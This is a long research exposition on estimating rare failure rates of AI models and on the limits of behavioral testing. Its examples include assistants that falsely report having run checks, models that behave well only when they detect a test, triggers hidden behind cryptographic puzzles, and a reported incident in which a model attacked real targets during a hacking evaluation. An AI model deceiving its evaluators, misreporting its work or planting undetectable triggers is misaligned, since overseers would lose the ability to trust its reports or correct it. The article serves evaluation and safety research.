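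For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The tests used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst-query risk over 10,000 to 90,000 queries and the aggregate risk over up to 500,000. In most cases, a failure meant that the model produced one exact harmful sentence or a keyword within it, because a single pass through the model gives the probability of either. A separate experiment used 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant, such as a cautious medical adviser, and measured how often each led the model to choose a misaligned multiple-choice answer, such as resisting a shutdown.

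The comparison method, log-normal, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
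| Worst-query risk, misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned answer | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line was better on every measure, and its advantage was largest for the behavior frequency, where a curve that is slightly too low produces a drastic underestimate. For the worst-query risk of a harmful sentence, the line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal method. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, so a developer relying on a single forecast could be badly misled. Testing with 1,000 queries instead of 100 reduced the average error by about 0.7.

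A model can phrase harmful help in many ways, so an exact sentence is a poor stand-in for it. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in each response. The average error for the worst-query risk was then only 0.17, partly because these probabilities were much higher. When the larger set contained a query above 50% but the test did not, the method correctly predicted this 75% of the time. This version requires a lot of sampling, since even 1,000 queries with 100 responses each take 100,000 responses. The researchers suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate the same probabilities with fewer responses, and Angell and colleagues' method could be used for this.

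A forecast from the fitted line comes with no confidence level. Jones and colleagues mention uncertainty estimates as future work, and say that the result can depend on which queries happened to be in the test. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. A change in the kinds of queries users send could make a forecast wrong even if the line fitted perfectly.

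### One query in 50,000 that always fails

The line describes queries that resemble the ten it was fitted to. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, for reasons unrelated to what makes other queries risky. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including such a query. If it doesn't include one, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and are the same as if the phrase had no effect.

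In the earlier example, the fitted line predicts an elicitation probability of 2% for the riskiest of 100,000 queries. But there is about an 86% chance that at least one of those queries contains the phrase, and a query with the phrase has an elicitation probability of 100%. The forecast of behavior frequency is off by much more. The line predicts that only about one query in 100 billion will fail more than half the time, while the true share is at least one in 50,000, about two million times higher. A service that handles a million queries a day would receive about 20 that contain the phrase.

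A closer fit would not help, because the ordinary queries carry no information about the phrase. Extreme-value theory describes the tail far enough out, but ten points can't show whether the test has reached that far. More queries would help, even with fewer responses to each. A tester who collects 100,000 responses from 1,000 queries learns a lot about queries that fail once in 100 attempts, but has only a 2% chance of finding the phrase. Sampling one response from each of 100,000 different queries raises that chance to 86%, because one response is enough to reveal a query that always fails.

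## Estimating a rate from the model's internals, without a failing input

Counting, importance sampling and splitting on real inputs all return zero if they never reach a failing input. The Alignment Research Center wants to calculate the failure rate from the model's weights and activations instead. The result could be above zero even if nobody had ever seen the model fail.

Wu and Hilton give an example in which the failure rate can clearly be estimated without a failing input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. If a model outputs the SHA-256 of its input, and one particular output counts as a failure, nobody knows a practical way to find an input that causes it. But the outputs behave like random bits, so the failure rate over a broad range of inputs should be about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

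The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a case closer to a real test, in which a judge flags a response only if three conditions hold. If each condition holds independently for one response in a million, the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester could estimate the three separate rates with a few million samples, but would need about 10¹⁸ to see all three conditions hold at once. The first method needs far fewer samples only because it assumes independence, the same assumption that failed when engineers multiplied the failure rates of separately written programs.

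### From n samples to n² synthetic ones

Wu and Hilton call their approach activation extrapolation. Like Parulekar and Liu's later version of splitting, it fits a distribution to the model's activations and estimates how often that distribution would produce the failure. Their main method of this kind is quadratic logit decomposition.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations from which it computes its final logits.
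2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, with no correlation between perpendicular directions.
3. Find the smallest move away from the average activation that would make the model output the target token, and note its direction.
4. Split each activation into a part *a* that lies along this direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b* to get n² synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token.

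With n at 65,536, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. For each *b*, the values of *a* that produce the token form a single interval, so the computer sorts the *a*'s once and counts how many fall inside each interval, instead of checking the activations one by one.

A simplified version of the coding assistant shows why recombining helps. Suppose it invents a check whenever two internal quantities, *a* and *b*, add up to more than 6. The two are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so 1,000 sessions have only a 1% chance of containing a failure. But pairing each session's *a* with every session's *b* gives a million pairs, of which about 11 on average add up to more than 6.

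The gain depends on both parts contributing to the failure. By Wu and Hilton's formulas, detecting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ takes roughly 32,000 samples if *a* and *b* contribute equally, 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other, and a billion if only *a* contributes, the same as ordinary sampling.

The method also treats *a* and *b* as independent, but the rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. In the example, *b* might always be the same size as *a*, with a random sign. The correlation would be zero, but the true failure rate would be about 60 times the estimate. The estimate can also be too high. If *b* is never positive when *a* is above 3, and *a* is never positive when *b* is above 3, the true rate is at most two in a billion, and the estimate is more than 5,000 times that.

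More samples don't correct either error. When Wu and Hilton ran the method with far more samples than usual, its accuracy improved and then leveled off, still below that of importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, since enough samples should have removed any error from an uneven split.

### Following a distribution through the network

Quadratic logit decomposition still runs the model on samples, and it models only the last set of activations. The Alignment Research Center has also proposed starting from the test distribution and calculating the distribution of activations layer by layer. This requires the judge to be a neural network too, so that the tester can attach it to the model and treat the pair as one larger network that outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

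The simplest version, Gaussian propagation, models each layer's activations as a multivariate normal distribution, defined by a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair.

1. Write down the averages and covariances of the inputs.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. This step is exact, because a weighted sum of jointly normal variables is also normal.
3. Apply the layer's nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is no longer normal, so calculate its averages and covariances and continue with the normal distribution that has the same ones.
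4. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the probability of a failure.

The third step can badly distort the tail. A normally distributed activation with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58 after ReLU. Under a normal distribution with those values, the chance of exceeding 3 is about four in a million. The true chance is about one in 740, because ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the approximation is about 300 times too low. In a wide network, the next layer adds up many such activations, which usually brings the distribution closer to normal again.

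The Center also considered describing each layer as a sum of independently varying features, but choosing the features is difficult. A "lethality" feature might be crucial for predicting a catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs, so a procedure that optimizes overall fit could leave it out. The Center calls finding a better criterion a major open question.

### A network that computes the same bit twice

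The Center considers layer-by-layer modeling fundamentally flawed, and illustrates why with a two-layer network. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer passes on the input x and the bit h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two bits match.

The bits always match, so the network always outputs 1. But a simple description of the first layer's activations can't capture how the bit depends on x. At the second layer, the method therefore treats the two bits as independent coin tosses and estimates the probability of a match as 0.5. If a mismatch counted as a failure, the method would estimate a 50% failure rate when the true rate is zero.

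To get this right, the method would have to account for the fact that both layers perform the same computation, which means modeling all the layers together. If the model of the activations gives some probability to combinations that no input could produce, it will predict mismatches in networks that check their own work, although such checks always pass. If it allows only combinations that some input could produce, it describes a real distribution of inputs, and the estimate can be above zero only if that distribution includes a failing input. In that case, the tester still has to search for a failing input.

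The second option also rules out some sensible estimates. Suppose a network is equally likely to never fail or to fail on exactly one of N possible inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A reasonable estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2N), but a tester limited to real distributions of inputs would generally have to answer zero. The Center tentatively proposes tracking only summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution have them.

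### What the training process knew

Probably no fast method can estimate failure rates accurately for every network. The problem is at least NP-hard, so such a method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe can't be solved quickly.

The Center's example is a model that fails exactly when its input, read as a list of true and false values, satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a set of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄", that must all be true. Even deciding whether any input satisfies such a formula is NP-hard.

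A rough estimate is still easy. A random input satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time, so if the clauses are independent, it satisfies all C of them with probability (7/8)^C. For one formula with three clauses and five variables, this gives 67%, while the true figure is 62.5% (20 of the 32 possible inputs). For formulas drawn at random, (7/8)^C is exactly right on average. But if someone chose the formula because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low.

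Training also selects a model's weights, so treating a trained model as a random network would give a terrible estimate. The Center replies that the training process must have had enough information to make the selection, and that an estimator could use the same information. The estimator would start by treating the weights as random, then revise its estimate at each step of training. The Center hopes that if the model sometimes fails deliberately, the estimate will reflect whatever training put in the model to cause those failures, but it doesn't expect the estimate to be accurate for every accidental failure.

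This hope is unproven, and it depends on having a record of training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so well that someone reading its code learns nothing useful beyond what its outputs show. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, accepts that weights disguised in this way would defeat any analysis of the finished model in the worst case. The plan is therefore to record each new structure as training adds it, which an outside auditor who receives only the final weights could not do.

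### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, the Center has organized its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that an estimator that reasons from a network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling, given a suitable explanation of that structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and may be just as incomprehensible to people. In the time it takes to run the network on N random inputs, up to a constant factor, the estimator must achieve

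mean squared error ≤ (variance of the network's output) / N,

which is the error from averaging N sampled outputs.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined. The main idea is never to assume that behavior on untested inputs resembles behavior on tested ones. Suppose an analysis of a network with 2ⁿ possible inputs suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 of the inputs someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because the trials revealed only what happens on those 100 inputs. An estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This restriction makes sense for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test.

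As stated so far, the principle could be satisfied by an explanation that simply contains the answer. To prevent this, the Center requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version also requires that a second process, running alongside training, can find the explanation in about the time that training takes, which would roughly double the compute needed for training.

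Matching sampling is a low standard for rare failures. If the failure rate p is below 1/N, always answering zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller than sampling's error of about p/N. The principle is useful for rare failures only if the Center is also right that a method able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

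### Random networks and trained ones

The best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights and normally distributed random inputs. (Wu here is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of Wu and Hilton.) Its method, cumulant propagation, extends Gaussian propagation. Cumulants are a series of statistics that starts with averages and covariances. The later ones measure how far a distribution departs from normal, so tracking more of them describes each layer better.

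For a fixed number of layers and a certain class of nonlinear functions, the method can provably reach high accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments on networks with 256 activations per layer, using the same amount of arithmetic, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The programs are not yet optimized, so they often take longer to run than sampling even when they do less arithmetic.

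The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers counted an event whenever a number in the network's last layer exceeded 3, and gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples would take. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same computation would miss such an event 99% of the time. The method beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million. These errors are averages over many random networks, so they don't provide a confidence level for any particular network.

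The method does not carry over to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the method tracks only the low-order ones. It would need some form of advice, updated throughout training, about which high-order ones to track.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how difficult it is to analyze even very small trained networks this way. It includes networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 parameters, the researchers calculated from the weights that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, which was very close to the measured rate. For one with 32 parameters, their method was roughly as efficient as sampling. For one with 432 parameters, they identified what several neurons compute but could not use this to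 estimate its accuracy competitively with sampling. They would consider doing so a major research breakthrough.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) notes that nobody can analyze how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve simple, randomly generated math problems, although running the model would show this. Christiano, the Center's executive director, thinks it very likely that such behavior has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that the explanation can be found without much more difficulty than training the model. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

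### The inputs still have to come from somewhere

Even a perfect method of this kind would give a failure rate only on P, and it would need P in a form it could calculate with. The random networks take independent random numbers as input, which are much simpler than coding tasks. A tester could attach a generator that turns random numbers into tasks, but the method would then have to analyze the generator, the assistant and the judge as one large network.

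The Center would fit a distribution to recorded requests from real users and then calculate the model's behavior on it. It is willing to learn about the requests from samples because nothing has shaped them to look good to testers, as training may have done to the model. According to its researcher, the Center has spent very little time on this problem.

Wu and Hilton suggest making P wide enough that every input the model could receive in use has at least a tiny probability. An estimate that needs no failing input could in principle detect a danger even if such a P almost never produces the inputs that trigger it. But a very wide P would consist mostly of strange inputs, on which a harmless model might also do strange things, so failure would have to be defined as something no model could do by accident. The tester also has to know which inputs to include, which is impossible for an input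 that only the AI can foresee.

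## Situations the test distribution leaves out

Version A of the coding assistant never claims to have run a check that it didn't run. Version B responds exactly as A does unless the project contains a certain configuration file, in which case it always claims to have run the tests, whether or not it has. If P never produces a project with that file, the two versions have the same response probabilities for everything the tester can send.

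Let D be the complete record of a test, with every input and every response. The probability of D is the product, over all the tests, of P(x) and the probability that the model gives response y to input x. P(x) doesn't depend on the model, and the second factor is the same for both versions whenever P(x) is above zero. Therefore, for every possible record,

Pr[D | A] = Pr[D | B].

By Bayes' rule, a tester who thought B half as likely as A before the test should still think so afterwards, however many inputs the test had. Yet the two versions have different dispositions, because B would invent a check if someone gave it the file.

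Importance sampling doesn't help, because a failure on a project that P never produces gets a weight of zero.

The argument concerns only the model's responses. The two versions have different weights, so someone who understood the weights could tell them apart. The argument also shows only that no test on P can make B less likely relative to A, not that B is likely.

### A trigger that is rare in testing and common in use

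Now suppose that P does produce the trigger, with probability ε. The probability that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, so a long enough test will probably find it. The danger is a trigger that is much more common in use than in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then driven where it snows on nearly every trip. Another example is a chatbot tested on few toxic messages and then used by people whose messages are nearly all toxic.

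Srivastava calculates how wrong an estimate of the failure rate in deployment must then be. The highest frequency the trigger can have under P is ε, and the lowest it can have in deployment is δ, which is unrelated to confidence here. L is the difference between the model's failure rates with and without the trigger, so L = 1 if the model always fails with the trigger and never without it.

The proof compares a safe model with one that has the trigger.

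1. On a single test, the two models can give different results only if the trigger comes up, which has a probability of at most ε.
2. The trigger stays away for all m tests with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, and the results are then the same for both models.
3. In use, the two failure rates differ by at least δL, so any estimate is at least δL/2 away from one of them.
4. Suppose a coin toss decides which model the tester gets. When the results don't distinguish the models, the tester can only guess, and half of all guesses are wrong. The estimate therefore falls nearer the wrong rate with probability at least (1 − ε)^m / 2.
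5. Multiplying the two gives an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For at least one of the two models, the expected error must be that large.

Let ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.5 and L = 1, and suppose the tester runs m = 100,000 tests. The chance that no test contains the trigger is about 90%, so the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The true failure rate in use is 0% for one model and 50% for the other, and any method of estimating it from these tests will be off by at least 11 percentage points, on average, for at least one of them. The smallest achievable worst-case error is about twice this bound. To achieve it, a tester who sees no failures should estimate about 24%, which leads to an average error of about 24 points for either model.

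After 100,000 tests without a failure, the ordinary guarantee puts an upper bound of 0.003% on a model's failure rate on the test distribution P. This bound is correct for the unsafe model, whose failure rate on P is only 0.0001%, even though the model fails half the time in use.

With 3 million tests, the trigger would appear at least once with 95% probability, and the bound would fall to 0.6 percentage points. How much the tester can learn depends on how m compares with 1/ε. If ε is zero, the bound stays at δL/4 no matter how many tests the tester runs. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case models and that the result doesn't imply typical trained models have hidden triggers.

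### Testers who adapt, and testers who look inside

A red team chooses each question based on earlier answers. For adaptive testers like this, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so it does not rule out an adaptive tester estimating the failure rate to within one in a million.

In the theorem's construction, a random function marks each possible input as a trigger with probability ε, so earlier answers give no clue about where the triggers are. Triggers placed this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the theorem doesn't show that a red team could miss a failure that is common in use.

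Srivastava gets that stronger conclusion by using a trapdoor function, a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, and the unsafe model fails when the function turns the second part into the first. Whoever supplies the inputs in deployment knows the secret and can make every one cause a failure. A tester without the secret would almost never produce such an input. The tester must also be unable to compute the function in the forward direction, because otherwise they could pick any second part and calculate the matching first part. The result therefore doesn't cover a tester who can extract the function from the model's weights.

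Srivastava also shows that a tester can estimate the failure rate in use with the help of a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags when the trigger is active. The result assumes that the tester knows the probe's sensitivity and specificity and has random inputs from Q. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.8, about 62,000 inputs from Q and as many from P are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

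These assumptions are hard to meet, and the second makes the probe seem almost unnecessary. A tester with random inputs from Q and a reliable judge could get the same accuracy by running the model on about 740 of those inputs and counting the failures. A probe would be more useful for failures that no judge can recognize from the response. But measuring the probe's sensitivity requires examples of the trigger, and testers have none if the trigger hasn't been found.

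### Dates, puzzles and inputs only the AI expects

A careful tester might think to include snow or an unusual configuration file in the test distribution P. Other triggers are harder to include, even for a tester who suspects them.

Test distributions can leave out future dates. If the assistant relies on the date in its instructions, the tester can put a false one there. But if it checks the date against the news, the tester would have to invent convincing news for next year.

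The test distribution can also leave out the solution to a hard puzzle. The Alignment Research Center imagines a system that picks a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve eventually, and behaves well until the solution appears. For example, it could wait for a text containing the prime factors of a published 600-digit number. The system can check the factors with one multiplication, but no tester can write the input. Widening the test distribution to include every possible text doesn't help much, because random digits would match a given 300-digit factor about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. A person planting such a trigger could use a digital signature instead, since anyone can verify a signature but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

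A system might also predict, better than its testers can, what the world will look like when it has a good opportunity to do harm, and wait for inputs that match. The Center's only answer is that an estimate of the failure rate would have to include any information the system has about its future inputs.

The Center argues that even a deceptive system that is extremely good at recognizing training will probably misjudge it now and then, which gives tests a chance to expose it. Suppose the assistant invents checks whenever it thinks nobody is looking, and it wrongly thinks so in one test in 10,000. Its failure rate on P is then 10⁻⁴, and 30,000 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. This argument applies to a system that misbehaves unless it notices a test. It is much weaker for a system that behaves well unless it sees the factors of a 600-digit number, because that system would almost never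 mistake a test for its trigger.

### Signs of being tested

Testers worry most about a model that misbehaves only when it isn't being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a system evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on any signal correlated with whether it is in an evaluation. The signal could be a notice about reviewers, or a project that is tidier than real ones. The system doesn't need to understand what a test is. It may have learned habits that work only on test-like inputs, or it may be pursuing different aims in different settings, and the test results can be the same in both cases.

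Santos-Grueiro's theorem adds this signal to the argument about versions A and B. If two systems behave identically in every interaction the test can produce, with every signal that can accompany it, then any given set of results is as likely from one as from the other. The theorem assumes that the second system is a real possibility, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

A small simulation shows how large the effect could be. Agents cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts but appear only half the time in deployment. One agent always steers away from the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent 0.008%. In deployment, the cautious agent's failure rate was 0.024%, and the other's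 was 48.4%.

Santos-Grueiro then built a language model with a switch of this kind. He trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to print the label "refuse" when its standing instructions indicated an evaluation and "comply" when they indicated deployment. With the instructions used in training, it printed the intended label for every new prompt. But when he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it printed the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. It printed "refuse" 458 times when the reworded instructions indicated an evaluation and 501 times when they indicated deployment. The model had apparently learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of a test. Ordinary training can therefore install such a switch, but this experiment doesn't measure how often that happens by accident.

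Santos-Grueiro also shows that a system's behavior can differ between testing and deployment only to the extent that its inputs reveal which one it is in. A closely related bound is easier to use. Suppose tests and real sessions are equally common, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the model sees, can tell them apart 60% of the time. The failure rate in deployment can then exceed the rate in tests by at most 20 percentage points. This bound is useful for common failures but not for rare ones. To guarantee a difference of at most one in 100,000, the guesser could be right at most 50.0005% of the time.

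Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that examines new models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show how well the model can recognize tests, because the model might also suspect a test with many real users. It also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

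Anthropic's audit comes closer to answering that second question. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the judge found such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Both matter more for a guarantee than awareness does, because recognizing every test would not undermine the results if the model behaved the same way regardless.

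Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. In 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on a simulated network with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software.

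Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

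Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized the evaluation. Both explanations fit these results but imply different behavior in real use, so repeating the same evaluation wouldn't show which is right. Researchers would have to vary how realistic the test looks or examine what the models do outside it.

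### Situations too dangerous to sample

A tester could add snow to P after learning that it matters. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the most important situations can't be added this way. Nobody can give a system far more capable than people the power to kill everyone, record whether it does so, and correct it afterwards. All the evidence has to come from safe conditions, so good behavior must carry over to dangerous conditions that nobody has sampled.

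Yudkowsky adds that a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems may not appear until the system is already dangerous. Researchers can try to provoke those problems in weaker systems first, but only if they correctly predict them.

Testers can simulate a dangerous situation, for instance with an imitation power grid that the system appears to control, but the results are informative only if the system would treat a real grid the same way. A system that recognized the imitation could behave well for that reason. It could also do harm by mistaking a real grid for an imitation, which is close to how Mythos 5 reasoned about its targets.

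How much the omitted situations matter depends on the claim being tested. A tester can safely watch a coding assistant report a thousand checks it never ran, and can sample the situations in which users would encounter such reports. Yudkowsky, however, is concerned with failures that would kill everyone, leaving nobody to record the result. He says the problem is solvable in principle, but that researchers are not on course to solve it in time.

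### Green, grue and misaligned functions

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes the stronger claim that testing can never reliably establish that a model is aligned with human values. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he argues that a language model could face an effectively infinite number of situations, and that any set of tests covers a tiny part of them. For every well-behaved function that fits the test results, infinitely many others fit equally well but misbehave in situations that weren't tested.

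Arvan's example in Scientific American compares a model that tells people the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. All the evidence from before that moment fits both models. The date has passed, but the example works just as well with a later one. Arvan applies the same reasoning to researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they too observe the model in only a few situations.

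The argument comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. Call something "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims differ about emeralds first examined after that date.

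If Goodman's puzzle defeats safety tests, it also defeats every other inference from experience, including the belief that a bridge will hold tomorrow. It would also defeat Arvan's own remedy, which is to keep AI in line as societies do with people, through policing and social incentives. A system that responds to incentives today might stop responding next January. People still rely on some patterns and not others, and the useful question is whether they have good reason to rely on particular patterns in a language model's behavior.

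One reason to prefer "green" to "grue" is that "green" seems simpler, because its definition doesn't mention a date. Goodman anticipated this argument and replied that which word seems simpler depends on the language one starts from. He defined "bleen" to apply to things that are examined before the date and are blue, or are not examined before it and are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", which would mean grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was to trust the words that people have long used to make successful predictions.

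Training gives us a standard that depends less on our vocabulary. A switch that flips on a certain day has to be encoded in the model's weights, and training strengthens what improves the model's score on its examples. If no example depends on the date, the score doesn't favor the switch. This makes most of Arvan's functions improbable, though it doesn't rule them out. Santos-Grueiro also allows that a model's built-in tendencies could determine how it behaves outside the test.

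The infinite number of bad functions rules out certainty, but it matters little to a statistical guarantee, which never offers certainty. A reviewer could still give a total probability of 0.1% to all the models that turn bad on some future day, and divide it among infinitely many days by halving the share with each successive day.

### When the emerald can tell that someone is looking

Simplicity and training history are good grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that a model's behavior will change on an arbitrary date, but weaker grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that it changes when the model recognizes a test. The way emeralds form can't make their color depend on whether anyone examines them, but training can make a model's behavior depend on whether it is being tested. Suppose a grader penalizes invented checks only when it compares the report with the log. Then "report accurately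 when someone will check" gets as much reward as "always report accurately", and could get more because skipping a slow test suite saves time. A model trained on a lot of text about AI evaluations may also need little extra machinery to recognize one.

This limits how much a clean test should reassure anyone. Suppose a reviewer gives a 90% probability to the assistant never inventing checks, 9% to its inventing one in every 10,000 sessions regardless of circumstances, and 1% to its inventing them only in real use because it recognizes every test. After 100,000 clean sessions, the second possibility falls below 0.001%. The third rises slightly, to 1.1%, because an assistant that recognizes every test would also produce a clean run. More tests of the same kind would leave that probability at about 1.1%.

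For some failures, a developer can avoid this problem by letting real sessions run as usual and then choosing at random which ones to review. The assistant can't react to the choice because it is made after the sessions end. If the assistant invents checks in real use, they will appear in the sample at the rate at which they occur, provided the judge catches them. But the failures will have reached users before anyone reviews them, so the method suits invented checks but not catastrophes. The results also apply only to the period the sessions came from.

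### When the rate in use is enough

For many decisions, the failure rate in use is enough. Version B of the assistant has a bad disposition that version A lacks, but if no customer ever has the configuration file, the two give identical service. A company choosing on cost and reliability would then have no reason to prefer either one.

On this pragmatic view, the argument about indistinguishable models is correct but often irrelevant. The company wants to know how many failures to expect and what each will cost, and it can work this out from the failure rate on Q and the number of sessions. Santos-Grueiro's conclusion is compatible with this, since he regards behavioral tests as useful for finding failures, putting a limit on how often they occur within the conditions tested, and reducing risk. He objects only to treating the tests as proof that a property holds everywhere. Zare also asks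 for evidence that a model's dispositions stay stable under perturbation, changes in its inputs and changes in its incentives.

Knowing how often the assistant misbehaves in use is not enough when the harm is more serious than an invented check. If a rare trigger would make the assistant destroy a hospital's records, the company needs to know about the trigger before anyone encounters it.

The rate in use can also change because of what people learn or decide. Someone who discovers the trigger can send it on purpose, as often as they like, so its past frequency no longer matters. A company may also respond to a good record by letting the assistant release code without human review. Q then includes sessions where nobody is due to check the assistant's report, unlike the sessions that produced the record.

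## When deployment differs from the test: how far a bound carries over

The coding assistant's guarantee covers sessions from the tester's script, but customers will bring different projects in different proportions. The failure rate could be higher in use, by an amount that depends on how much more often the deployment distribution Q produces particular test inputs than the test distribution P does, and on how often Q produces inputs that P can't.

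### Familiar inputs and new ones

For an input x that P can produce, the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times likelier x is in use than in the test. Let W be the largest such ratio, and let ν (nu) be the probability that Q produces an input P cannot. The failure rate in use is the sum of Q(x) · e(x) over all inputs, where e(x) is the elicitation probability. Splitting the sum into familiar and new inputs gives

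Q(failure) = Σ (familiar x) Q(x) e(x) + Σ (new x) Q(x) e(x)

≤ W · Σ (familiar x) P(x) e(x) + Σ (new x) Q(x) = W · P(failure) + ν.

The inequality holds because Q(x) is at most W · P(x) on familiar inputs, and e(x) is at most 1 on new ones.

Suppose 300,000 clean tests have shown that the assistant's failure rate on P is at most 10⁻⁵. Slow test suites appear in 0.1% of test tasks but 5% of customers' tasks, so W is 50. Another 0.2% of customers' sessions use a programming language that the script never picks. The bound on the failure rate in use is then 50 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2%, or 0.25%, which is 250 times the bound on P. Most of that 0.25% comes from the new language, so running ten times as many clean tests would lower the bound only to 0.205%.

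This worst case assumes that the assistant invents a check in every session in the new language, and that all its failures on P are on slow tasks. The true rate could be far lower, even lower than on P. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic failure modes, similarly argues about larger harms that a difference between distributions doesn't establish that a system will fail, and that a greater distance between them doesn't always mean a greater risk.

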